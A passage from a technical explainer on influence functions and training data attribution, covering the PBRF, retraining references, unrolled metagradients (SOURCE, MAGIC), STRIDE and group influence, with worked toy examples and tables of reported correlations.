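(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/N)·ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The divergence penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training set. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the deleted example z, and the last term, which comes from damping, penalizes distance from the trained weights. Without the middle term, the trained weights would minimize the objective, so the weights move only because of the deletion.

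To get from here to the influence function, replace the network's outputs with straight-line functions of the weights and the divergence with its quadratic approximation. The gradient is then zero when

(G + λI)(θ − θₛ) = (1/N)·∇ℓ(z, θₛ)

This formula is the damped influence function with G used as the Hessian, evaluated at weights that need not be at a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes it as exact influence on a different object. The formula gives the slope exactly, but using that slope to estimate the effect of fully deleting an example introduces a linearisation error.

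For the three-number model stopped at 2.5, with no damping, the candidates for the effect of a deletion are as follows.

| Number removed | Continued training without it | The same, minus continued training on all three | PBRF | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +1 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1.17 |

The PBRF removes the drift, but its values differ from those obtained by subtracting a control run. The PBRF uses each number's pull at 2.5, where training stopped, whereas the control run compares two completed minimisations of the original objective. In this example, all the columns would correlate perfectly with one another because they differ only by a constant or a common factor. In a network, the drift can vary from one deletion to the next, which can lower the correlations.

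### Measuring the gaps

Bae and colleagues trained each network on the complete data, then ran every retraining procedure 20 times, each time leaving out one randomly chosen example. Cold starts used the original initial weights and batch order, and trained for 1.5 times the original number of epochs, or passes over the data. The other procedures started from the trained weights and ran for half the original number of epochs. To measure each step, they averaged the distance between the two resulting networks' outputs on the training set.

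For logistic regression, all five distances were zero to three decimal places. For a network with two hidden layers trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the warm-start gap was 2.97, the proximity gap 0.39 and the non-convergence gap 0.41. The linearisation error was 0.000 and the solver error 0.007. ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, had gaps between 4.1 and 4.9 on MNIST and errors of 0.001 and 0.002. The difference between gaps and errors was less clear-cut for a small transformer language model, which had warm-start and non-convergence gaps of about 58 and 62 and linearisation and solver errors of 5.0 and 3.3. These distances cannot be read as percentages of the total mismatch, because one step can partly undo another.

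The correlations between influence estimates and changes in test loss on MNIST show the same pattern.

| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Warm start, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Cold start, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
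| Warm start, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The multilayer perceptron is a plain network of fully connected layers, and the other four are convolutional networks of increasing complexity. The agreement with the PBRF is strong enough to be credible despite the small sample, though LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 shows that the order of the examples can still be poor. The cold-start correlations are much less precise. With 20 points, a Pearson correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.5. The perceptron's −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme points, since its rank correlation is 0.01. An appendix table in the same paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. The experiment shows that influence functions predict the PBRF far better than they predict a single retraining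 run, but it cannot rule out that they contain some information about retraining.

Bae and colleagues then varied the perceptron's training:

- Stronger weight decay reduced all five differences, because it makes the objective behave more like a strictly convex one.
- Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, since very wide networks behave almost linearly.
- Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap.
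- More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

In Bae and colleagues' experiments, depth had no strong effect, contrary to Basu and colleagues' finding. The two studies also disagree about warm starts. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from the trained weights and retraining from scratch gave similar weights and similar correlations, so they treated the warm start as a fair substitute. Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start gap was often the largest of the gaps they measured. They argue that the gaps were smaller in earlier evaluations because those used strong regularisation or training to convergence, and that practitioners often use neither.

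### The dispute over the right reference

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in networks estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and are not fragile. They also argue that this quantity is often more useful than the exact result of retraining, which most applications do not need. When training has stopped early, much of what retraining changes comes from training for longer, which they call a nuisance for anyone who wants to understand one example.

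They tested usefulness by giving random labels to 10% of the images in a subset of MNIST and ranking all the images by self-influence. The top 20% by the PBRF version of this score contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions did about as well. This result supports using the scores to find mislabelled images but does little to show which reference is right. A network that has not fully fitted a wrong label has a large loss and usually a large gradient on that image, so a score without any Hessian could also rank it highly.

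The argument about nuisance is stronger, and Bae and colleagues tested it without changing the objective. They continued training twice from the same weights, once on all the data and once without the deleted example, and measured the difference between the two runs. Across four datasets, this difference had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm starts and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. Much of the mismatch with warm starts therefore came from the lack of a control run, which can be added while keeping the original objective.

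The opposing view is that users usually want to know what training on the original objective would have produced without the example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, count the standard repairs to the Hessian among the reasons to doubt influence functions, because they move the scores away from the leave-one-out effect. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that the PBRF's unusual objective is tailored to be close to influence functions. If so, high agreement between influence scores and the PBRF is partly by design.

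The two positions differ in the extreme case where a network fits every training example exactly under squared error. Every per-example gradient is then zero, so every influence score and every change under the PBRF is also zero. A warm start without one example leaves the weights where they are, because they still fit the other examples perfectly. But a cold start without that example may produce a network that predicts something quite different. A score of zero correctly indicates that the example's gradient no longer pushes the trained weights, but it can be completely wrong as an estimate of how the model would have differed if it had never seen the example.

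Li and colleagues offer a rule that both sides could accept. They count a disagreement between the score and the reference as an estimation error only if both describe the same change, target and kind of retraining. By this rule, Bae and colleagues are right that a poor match with cold-start retraining does not prove that the calculation is bad. But a user may still need a quantity other than the PBRF, and anyone who presents influence scores as predictions of retraining still has to test them against retraining.

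### Further training as a reference

Wei and colleagues consider someone who has downloaded a finished model and has its final weights and training data, but may not have the training algorithm or any intermediate weights. This makes it hard to recover how much an example contributed during training. It is easier to determine how sensitive the finished model is to that example.

Their reference for sensitivity, which they call further training, starts from the final weights and trains on the ordinary loss. One run uses all the data and another leaves out example z. The score is

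E[f(θₛ + Δ₋z) − f(θₛ + Δ)]

where Δ₋z and Δ are the changes in the weights from further training without z and with all the data, and E is an average over random batch orders. Subtracting the second term removes the drift, as in Bae and colleagues' control run. If further training in the three-number example continues to convergence, it gives +1, +0.5 and −1.5, the true effects under the original objective. In a network it still starts from the trained weights, so it cannot reproduce a cold start.

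Gradient similarity and influence functions both follow from this definition if the changes in the weights are small. Approximating the training loss by a straight line gives gradient similarity, while keeping the curvature gives an influence function with damping. For a model that has not converged, Wei and colleagues also derive an extra term that the standard formula leaves out. With no damping, the predicted change in the weights becomes

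(1/N)·H⁻¹[∇ℓ(z, θₛ) + ∇²ℓ(z, θₛ)·Δ]

In the three-number example Δ is +0.5, which raises the prediction for removing the 2 from 1/6 to 1/3, exactly the score it would have had at the minimum. So replacing J is not necessary to correct for early stopping on a quadratic objective. Earlier methods left out the correction term, and Wei and colleagues also left it out of their main experiments.

Those experiments covered four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10, and SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They removed 100 training examples one at a time on the tabular data and 50 on the other two, with 100 random seeds for each. They then compared the scores from eight methods with the results of further training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

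Gradient similarity was among the closest matches at the start of further training, but its accuracy decayed as training went on, at a rate that varied with the dataset. Influence functions that used iterative solvers stayed level or improved, but never matched the best early results of gradient similarity. A possible reason for these trends is that curvature matters more as the weights move further from the starting point. On CIFAR-10 and SST-2, the methods matched further training much less closely, and Wei and colleagues concede that they may not resemble it at all.

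Influence scores therefore correlate less strongly with a reference that keeps the ordinary training loss than with the PBRF, even when that reference includes a control run and starts from the same weights. Averaging over seeds improved the match in every case, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

Schioppa and colleagues had already found that influence scores become less predictive as retraining continues. They proved an upper bound on how far two training runs can separate after a small change in the loss. The bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, so a straight-line prediction can become useless even when both runs use the same batches in the same order. To test this, they reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and measured the loss on 16 test examples as training continued. For BERT, a language model they trained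 on SST-2, influence scores predicted the changes accurately after a few steps, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes soon fell to around zero. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the correlation started lower and also declined.

They concluded that influence scores can predict only a short period of fine-tuning, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test. To use the scores within that limit, they found the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test case, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On SST-2 this corrected many more errors than relabelling random examples from the same class. On CIFAR-10 the success rate improved by only 2%.

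### Single deletions in language models

Language model researchers have partly adopted Bae and colleagues' interpretation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, treats influence functions as an approximation to leave-one-out retraining only when the loss is strictly convex, and as an approximation to the PBRF for neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also covers the PBRF in its chapter on data attribution.

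Direct tests are rare because deleting a single example has a tiny effect on a large model, and each deletion requires a new training run. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained on 1,024 text sequences. The experiment removed 50 of the sequences one at a time and repeated this with 50 seeds, using the same seed for the complete run and the runs with a deletion, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Each deletion left one batch an example short, so the later batches did not shift. After both were averaged over the seeds, the correlation between the measured effects and the scores from LoGRA, an influence method that works on compressed gradients, was 0.36 across 487 passages of test text.

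That correlation is far below those with the PBRF but clearly above zero, with a reported interval of 0.35 to 0.38. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), which uses a method that differentiates through the training steps, likewise found almost no correlation for single runs of a small network but a much higher one after averaging over many seeds. Some of the near-zero correlations in earlier work may therefore be due to too few runs as well as a changed objective. The GPT-2 setting was also favourable, because one sequence in 1,024 is a far larger share of the data than one document in a commercial language model's training set.

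## Retraining without random subsets

The effect of deleting one training example is hard to measure because it is small compared with the difference between two training runs on the same data. Researchers therefore began removing large random subsets, which produces bigger changes and tests the scores of many examples at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50,000 examples typically moves the target up or down by 0.001, and that the target varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. Reducing the noise in one example's estimated effect to the size of the effect itself would take about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it. But if the effects are additive, the totals for random halves of the dataset vary with a standard deviation of about 0.11, more than twice the noise in a single run.

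In their 2024 paper on unrolled differentiation, Bae and colleagues saw this difference in practice. The LDS of every method they tested dropped sharply when the subsets left out only one example. Larger subsets gave higher scores but still required a lot of computation. For their small regression networks, they retrained 10,000 times per task, using 100 subsets with 100 seeds each.

### Datamodels and TRAK

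Datamodels, the regressions on which the LDS builds, turn such experiments directly into scores. For a subset S of the training data, a datamodel predicts the target as

b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

where the regression supplies the constant b and the scores wᵢ. The method uses no gradients or Hessian and does not require training to reach a minimum. Each score is the average effect of including an example, over random choices of the other examples and over seeds. The drawback is the number of retrainings. A regression with 50,000 unknown scores needs about 50,000 trained models, unless one assumes that most of the scores are zero.

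TRAK (2023) avoids most of this retraining by computing influence scores for a linear model built from the network's gradients. It then averages over several trained networks. Ilyas and Engstrom tested existing methods, including TRAK, on CIFAR-10 and found that they reached an LDS of only about 0.25 when the subsets left out a random 1% of the images.

### One gradient step by hand

Another way to predict retraining is to differentiate through the training steps themselves, which researchers call unrolling. Take the numbers 1, 2 and 6 again, with loss ½(θ − y)². Start at θ = 0 and use one number per step, in that order, with a step size of ½. If w is the weight on a number's loss, its step replaces θ with

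θ − ½·w·(θ − y)

With every w equal to 1, θ goes from 0 to 0.5, then 1.25, then 3.625. The second step uses the number 2 and takes θ from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.75w, so the slope of θ with respect to w is 0.75. The third step replaces θ with ½θ + 3, which halves the slope to 0.375. Removing the 2 should therefore lower the final θ by 0.375. Running the steps again with w = 0 for the 2 gives 3.25, which is exactly 0.375 lower.

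The same reasoning works for a network. Let ηₖ be the step size at step k, Hₖ the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch, and B the batch size. For each step k that used example z, removing z changes the final weights by approximately

(ηₖ/B)·(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ··· (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1})·∇ℓ(z, θₖ)

where T is the number of steps. The gradient on the right is the push that z gave the weights at step k. Each factor in brackets describes how a later step shrinks or stretches the resulting difference. Adding these terms over all the steps that used z, and multiplying by the target's gradient, gives the score.

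### SOURCE

Unrolling normally requires the weights from every step, which take up too much memory for a large network. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly by 2024 had 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, needs only a few saved sets of weights, called checkpoints.

SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and Hessians within each segment as varying around a fixed average. The long product then becomes a power of one matrix, and the sum over steps becomes a geometric series. Over K steps of size η, the push along a direction with curvature c is multiplied by

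(1 − e^(−ηKc))/c

Where the curvature c is large, this factor is close to 1/c, as in the influence function. In a nearly flat direction it is close to ηK, because the weights can move only a limited distance in K steps of size η. With K = 100 and η = 0.1, the factor is about 1 at curvature 1 and 9.5 at curvature 0.01, where the undamped influence function would give 100.

Damping the influence function with λ = 1/(ηK) gives similar values, 0.91 and 9.1. SOURCE with a single segment is therefore roughly a damped influence function whose damping constant is set by the length of training. With several segments, each later segment multiplies the earlier effects by e^(−ηKc), which nearly erases them where the curvature is strong but preserves them in flat directions.

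With six checkpoints and three segments, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn on every task when each method used a single trained model. When the methods averaged over ten models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

SOURCE also did well in two settings where the training history matters most. In the first, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values and stopped training after three epochs. Influence functions did worse than TracIn in this setting, though they had done better on fully trained models. In the second, they trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then only on digits rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE can treat each stage as a separate segment, which an influence function cannot do.

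SOURCE does not describe one exact run. It estimates an average over random batch orders, starting from fixed initial weights.

### MAGIC and the exact metagradient

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, removes SOURCE's approximations and also holds the batch order fixed. It computes the metagradient with the REPLAY algorithm, which starts from the gradient of the target with respect to the final model weights and works backwards through training. At each step, REPLAY loads the model weights and the batch, records how the target depends on each example's weight in the batch, and calculates the gradient with respect to the model weights before that step.

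One backward pass scores all the examples. In the three-number run, with θ as the target, the slope starts at 1. The last step gives the number 6 a slope of 2.375 and halves the slope that passes back. The step before gives the 2 a slope of 0.75 × ½ = 0.375 and halves the slope again, so the first step gives the 1 a slope of 0.5 × ¼ = 0.125.

REPLAY keeps only about log T sets of weights in memory and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, computing a metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. REPLAY also works for optimisers that carry extra quantities from step to step, because it can treat these as part of the model's state.

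Ilyas and Engstrom call the metagradient the exact influence function. The name can mislead because the metagradient is the slope of whatever weights the training algorithm produced, while the influence function in the earlier sections is the slope of a minimum of J.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth and need modification. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

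Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC in three settings. They trained a nine-layer image network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, to follow instructions. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same initial weights and data order, and compared the losses on test examples with MAGIC's predictions.

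With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, which the LDS does not measure. The predictions of TRAK and of an influence function with an approximate Hessian had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, because a straight-line prediction becomes less accurate further from the full dataset.

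This comparison favours MAGIC in one respect, because the older methods do not use the data order and so cannot predict effects that depend on it, however accurate their calculations are. Their low LDS in this test therefore does not show how well they predict the average over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom reply that predicting a single run is the harder problem, since perfect predictions for individual runs could be averaged into a perfect prediction for the algorithm, but predictions for individual runs cannot be recovered from an average.

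### Sketched metagradients

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query, so explaining 500 predictions takes 500 passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can compute the scores for any weighted combination of queries. The method then estimates each query's scores from a small number of well-chosen combinations.

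They propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE chooses them to reconstruct the whole matrix of scores, which has a row for each query and a column for each training example. SPELL chooses them to get a high LDS, which counts every query equally. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on short children's stories.

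| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

With a fifth of the passes, SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's LDS, but it still beat the other practical methods that Chen and colleagues tried with the same number of passes.

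Reconstructing the table accurately did not guarantee good predictions. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE's overall error was 16%, but its LDS was 0.34. SPELL had a higher LDS despite an error of 78%. The overall error depends mostly on the queries with the largest scores, so MAGE can reproduce those closely and still do badly on most of the others.

### One run and the objective

MAGIC's results show that scores can predict retraining almost perfectly in a deep network. But the scores predict how one run would have gone with the same initial weights and data order, and J contains neither of these. The table shows how much this can matter in the three-number example. It gives the change in the final θ when each number is removed, first for the run above and then for a run with the numbers in reverse order.

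| Number removed | Order 1, 2, 6 | Order 6, 2, 1 | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| 2 | −0.375 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 6 | −2.375 | −0.75 | −1 |

Both runs use the same data, loss, step size and starting weight. The scores in both columns match retraining exactly, but the scores for 1 and 2 change sign. In the first run, every number raises θ from a low starting point, and the last one has the most effect. In the second, the 6 comes first and the other two then lower θ.

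The difference disappears if every step uses all three numbers and training continues to convergence. The slopes then settle at the influence function's values, whatever the starting weight. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, because they have many minima and their training usually uses small batches and often stops early.

Chen and colleagues averaged their CIFAR-10 results over ten seeds, so the method works for more than one run. But they compared each seed's scores with retraining from that same seed, so the high average does not show that the ten sets of scores agree. Full-run metagradients have also failed in a small language model, and scores do not always transfer between seeds, as the section on repeated runs describes.

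### When the scores assume the wrong optimiser

The choice of optimiser gives more direct evidence that these scores depend on the algorithm. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so step size depends much less on gradient size.

In the three-number example, suppose the first step starts at θ = 0 and uses all three numbers. The average gradient is −3, or −1 if the 6 has weight zero, so plain gradient descent would take a step a third as long without the 6. AdamW's first step is the same length either way, because it divides the gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign. The effect of removing the 6 on the first step therefore depends on the optimiser, even though the loss is the same.

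Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the consequences for real models. They trained each model with AdamW, then repeated the run with one example left out of one step. They compared the resulting changes in loss with two sets of unrolled scores, one assuming plain gradient descent and one following AdamW's updates. The table gives the Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates (step sizes) they reported for each model.

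| Model and data | Learning rate | Scores assuming gradient descent | Scores following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
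| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Within each row, only the assumed update rule differs; the model, the data and the measured changes are the same. For both language models, assuming the correct rule raises the correlation by at least three quarters. If the scores reflected only the training objective, computing them would not require knowing which optimiser had minimised it.

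Even with the right optimiser, some error remains, because a straight-line approximation introduces a small error at each step and these errors build up over the rest of the run. Deng and colleagues found that the errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the removal. For examples removed near the end of training, the scores ranked the other members of the same batch almost perfectly. Their method also approximates the Hessian and, for the larger models, uses only a small share of the weights, so the low correlations at high learning rates do not show that an exact metagradient would fail. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC.

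### STRIDE and additivity

Every method in this section predicts the effect of removing a subset by adding up the scores of its members. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) relies on effects adding up even to calculate the scores, and it also assumes that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction. These assumptions greatly reduce the number of subset experiments needed. If 50 out of 11.4 million examples matter, on the order of 600 experiments are enough, as long as each example belongs to a suitable random selection of the subsets.

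Retraining a language model hundreds of times would still take too much compute, so STRIDE simulates the experiments. It leaves the trained model unchanged and learns a small adjustment to its outputs for each subset. The adjustment has to improve the model's predictions on that subset without changing its predictions on other data. Another term in the training loss pushes the adjustments towards additive effects. STRIDE then applies each adjustment to a query, records the change in loss, and looks for a sparse set of scores that explains these changes.

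Dagli and colleagues checked STRIDE's scores against models they had retrained on subsets. For four language models trained from scratch, with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights, STRIDE's LDS was between 0.16 and 0.18. It scored slightly higher than the best competing method on the three smaller models, and that method was too slow to run on the largest. On four fine-tuning datasets, STRIDE's LDS ranged from 0.16 to 0.40.

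With an LDS of 0.17, the scores account for only a few per cent of the differences between subsets. But this does not show that the true effects are non-additive. The simulated experiments may differ from real retraining, and Dagli and colleagues combine this error with any non-additivity in a single term that their method cannot separate. A higher LDS would not have confirmed that the effects are sparse either, because the method for calculating the scores favours sparse ones. Even with this bias, about a third of the 100,000 examples in one fine-tuning dataset received a nonzero score.

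MAGIC gives clearer evidence about additivity because its scores are exact slopes and its tests have no noise from changing seeds. Its LDS on the children's stories was above 0.99, which means that the effects of removing a random 5% of the data add up almost perfectly within one fine-tuning run. On CIFAR-10, where the network learned from scratch, additivity weakened as the share of data removed rose from 1% to 5%, with LDS falling from 0.91 to 0.78. These results apply to random subsets, which rarely contain all the examples that teach a network the same thing.

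## Retraining without groups of related examples

Many practical questions about training data concern a group of examples, such as everything from one website, all the labels from one annotator or every near-copy of one photograph. The usual estimate of a group's effect is the sum of its members' influence scores, called its group influence. Removing a group of similar examples tests this estimate harder than removing a random subset, because the training objective's response to losing similar examples together is often far from the sum of its responses to losing each one alone.

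### Why the objective's response is not a sum

For a group S, the group influence is

(1/N)·∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂), summed over the examples i in S

The factor in front of the sum comes from the full dataset and is the same for every example. The estimate for a group therefore equals the sum of the estimates for its examples, for any dataset.

If we remove both 1 and 2 from the data 1, 2 and 6, only the 6 is left, and the fitted value rises from 3 to 6. The two influence scores, 2/3 and 1/3, predict a rise of only 1. Even the exact effects of removing 1 and 2 separately, which are 1 and 1/2, add up to only 1.5. They fall short because removing the 1 raises the fitted value by 1 when the 2 is still in the data, but by 2.5 when the 2 has already been removed.

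The curvature causes this. One Newton step for the whole group changes the weights by

(1/N)·[H − (1/N) Σ ∇²ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂)]⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ, θ̂)

where both sums run over the group. The group's curvature now sits inside an inverse, so the expression does not split into one term per example. Removing 1 and 2 takes away two thirds of the curvature, and dividing by the remaining third turns the predicted rise of 1 into the true rise of 3.

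The target can also make effects non-additive. Suppose the target is the loss on a query with the value 2, which is ½(θ − 2)². Moving θ from 3 to 4 raises this loss by 1.5, but moving it three times as far, from 3 to 6, raises the loss by 7.5, which is five times as much. The effects on the query's loss would therefore not add up even if the movements of the weights did.

### Redundant and complementary examples

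Two examples are redundant if either can stand in for the other. Suppose a weight w affects the loss on only two training examples, which are identical and each have loss ½(w − 10)². A small penalty of 0.05w² pulls w towards zero. The sum of the losses and the penalty is lowest at w = 9.52. Removing one copy lowers w by only 0.43, because the other copy still pulls it towards 10. Removing both lowers it to zero. The influence scores are −0.23 each and sum to −0.45, so the true effect of removing both is 21 times as large as the scores predict.

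Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a formula for this case. For k identical copies in a linear model, the Newton step equals the group influence divided by

1 − k·h

where h is the leverage of one copy. Here h is 0.476, so removing one copy means dividing by 0.524, while removing both means dividing by 0.048. A low score for a duplicated example is therefore accurate as a description of that one copy, but says little about what the model would lose with all of them. The divisor approaches zero when the copies supply nearly all the curvature in their direction, so that few other examples constrain the weights there.

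Complementary examples are the opposite of redundant ones, because the model needs both. In Heidari and colleagues' example, a model needs one of groups 1 and 2 and one of groups 3 and 4 to succeed, so a model trained only on groups 1 and 3 would fail if either were removed. Removing either group loses one success, but removing both also loses only one. Adding up the effects of single removals therefore underestimates the effect of removing redundant examples together and overestimates it for complementary ones.

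### Strong correlations with the wrong sizes

Koh and colleagues expected influence functions to be inaccurate for large groups of similar examples, and designed their test to make the errors as large as possible. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including the hospital records, e-mails and dog-and-fish photographs used in earlier studies. They removed 1,700 different groups from each dataset, with each group holding between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, some had similar gradients, and others contained the examples with the most positive or negative scores for one test case. They also removed random groups for comparison.

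The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison, although the predictions were often far too small. The three-number example has the same pattern.

| Pair removed | Sum of influence scores | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | +3 |
| 1 and 6 | −1/3 | −1 |
| 2 and 6 | −2/3 | −2 |

When a model fits only a mean, the true effect of removing a share p of the data is always 1/(1 − p) times the predicted effect. If all the removed groups are the same size, this factor is the same for each, so it doesn't change the Pearson or Spearman correlation between predicted and true effects. For example, if each group contains two thirds of the data, every prediction is a third of the true change, but the correlation is still perfect. Even when group sizes range from 1% to 25% of the data, the factor varies only from 1.01 to 1.33.

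The scores underestimated the effects of removing groups, except for groups whose removal should lower the loss on a test case. The curvature of the loss probably explains this exception. A convex loss lies on or above its tangent, so for a given movement of the weights, a straight-line prediction understates increases in the loss and overstates decreases. Overstating a decrease can offset underestimating how far the weights move. Adding data also reverses the usual bias, so the score overestimates the effect. If we add a second 6 to the three numbers, the predicted rise in the mean is 1, but the actual rise is only 0.75.

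Newton steps matched most of the actual effects closely, so the influence estimates' errors came mainly from keeping the Hessian fixed. But the theory did not explain why the correlations were so high. For the loss on the removed examples, Koh and colleagues proved that the Newton estimate lies between the influence estimate and a multiple of it, apart from a small remainder. If the strongest curvature is 1,000 times the penalty's, that multiple is about 500,000. The bound therefore allows almost any ranking of the groups, but the measured effects lay along a narrow curve.

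No such bound holds in general for predictions on a test case, and Koh and colleagues constructed data where the predicted and Newton effects had opposite signs. Fitting a line to the points (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −2) and (2, 1) shows how such errors can arise. The least-squares line has a slope of zero. Removing the fourth point has a score of +0.2 for the slope and removing the fifth has −0.2, so the sum predicts no change. But refitting the line to the other three points gives a slope of 0.5. The scores miss this change because they all use the Hessian of the full data, in which the slope and the line's height at x = 0 can vary independently. Once the two points are removed, the x-values no longer average zero, so the best value of one depends on the other.

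### Scoring sources in place of examples

Sometimes the group is the natural unit, and its members' individual scores matter little. Koh and colleagues studied two such cases. In the first, simple rules had labelled texts according to whether a chemical causes a disease. Ranking the rules by the group influence of their examples gave the same order as ranking them by their actual effects on the test loss. A rule's influence increased with the number of texts it labelled but not with its accuracy. This was partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing one that labelled many texts changed the balance between the classes.

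The second case study examined crowdworkers who wrote sentences for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence, though retraining without the most prolific worker's 35,000 examples made overall test performance worse. Both case studies used linear classifiers, so they support scoring data sources by group influence only for linear classifiers.

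### Rescaling the scores

Rubinstein and Hopkins pointed out that if most examples have similar leverage, the correction factor 1/(1 − h) is nearly the same for all of them, so leaving it out preserves their order. This would explain the correlation that Koh and colleagues left unexplained. But on photographs of cats and dogs, with 2,048 features and 9,600 examples, the relation between predicted and actual effects depended on how Rubinstein and Hopkins chose the groups. Groups with larger predicted effects sometimes had smaller actual ones, while the rescaled predictions stayed accurate.

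The rescaled influence of a group is the sum of its members' rescaled scores, so the group of a given size with the most rescaled influence is easy to find by taking the examples with the highest scores. But each rescaling factor accounts only for the curvature lost when one example is removed and all the others remain. The table shows both sums for the examples above, where each rescaled score equals the exact effect of removing that example alone.

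| Estimate | 1 and 2 removed from 1, 2 and 6 | Both identical copies removed | Two points removed from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | +1 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Sum of rescaled scores | +1.5 | −0.87 | −0.21 |
| Refitting | +3 | −9.52 | +0.5 |

Rescaling barely helps with the two copies, and it gives the wrong sign for the line. These failures are consistent with the guarantee that Rubinstein and Hopkins proved, which assumes that different examples overlap little in the directions they constrain. Near-duplicates break this assumption because two copies constrain exactly the same direction. When the assumption holds, in a linear regression with random features, the rescaled sum stays close to the Newton step as long as the group is much smaller than N/√d, even when the number of weights d is comparable to the number of examples N. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 weights, that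 means groups much smaller than 200.

In their analysis of logistic regression with Gaussian features, Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out how the errors grow with the size of the group. For k randomly chosen examples, the gap between the group influence and the Newton step is about √(kd)·(k + d)/N², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Removing the group moves the weights by about √(kd)/N, so the relative gap is

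k/N + d/N

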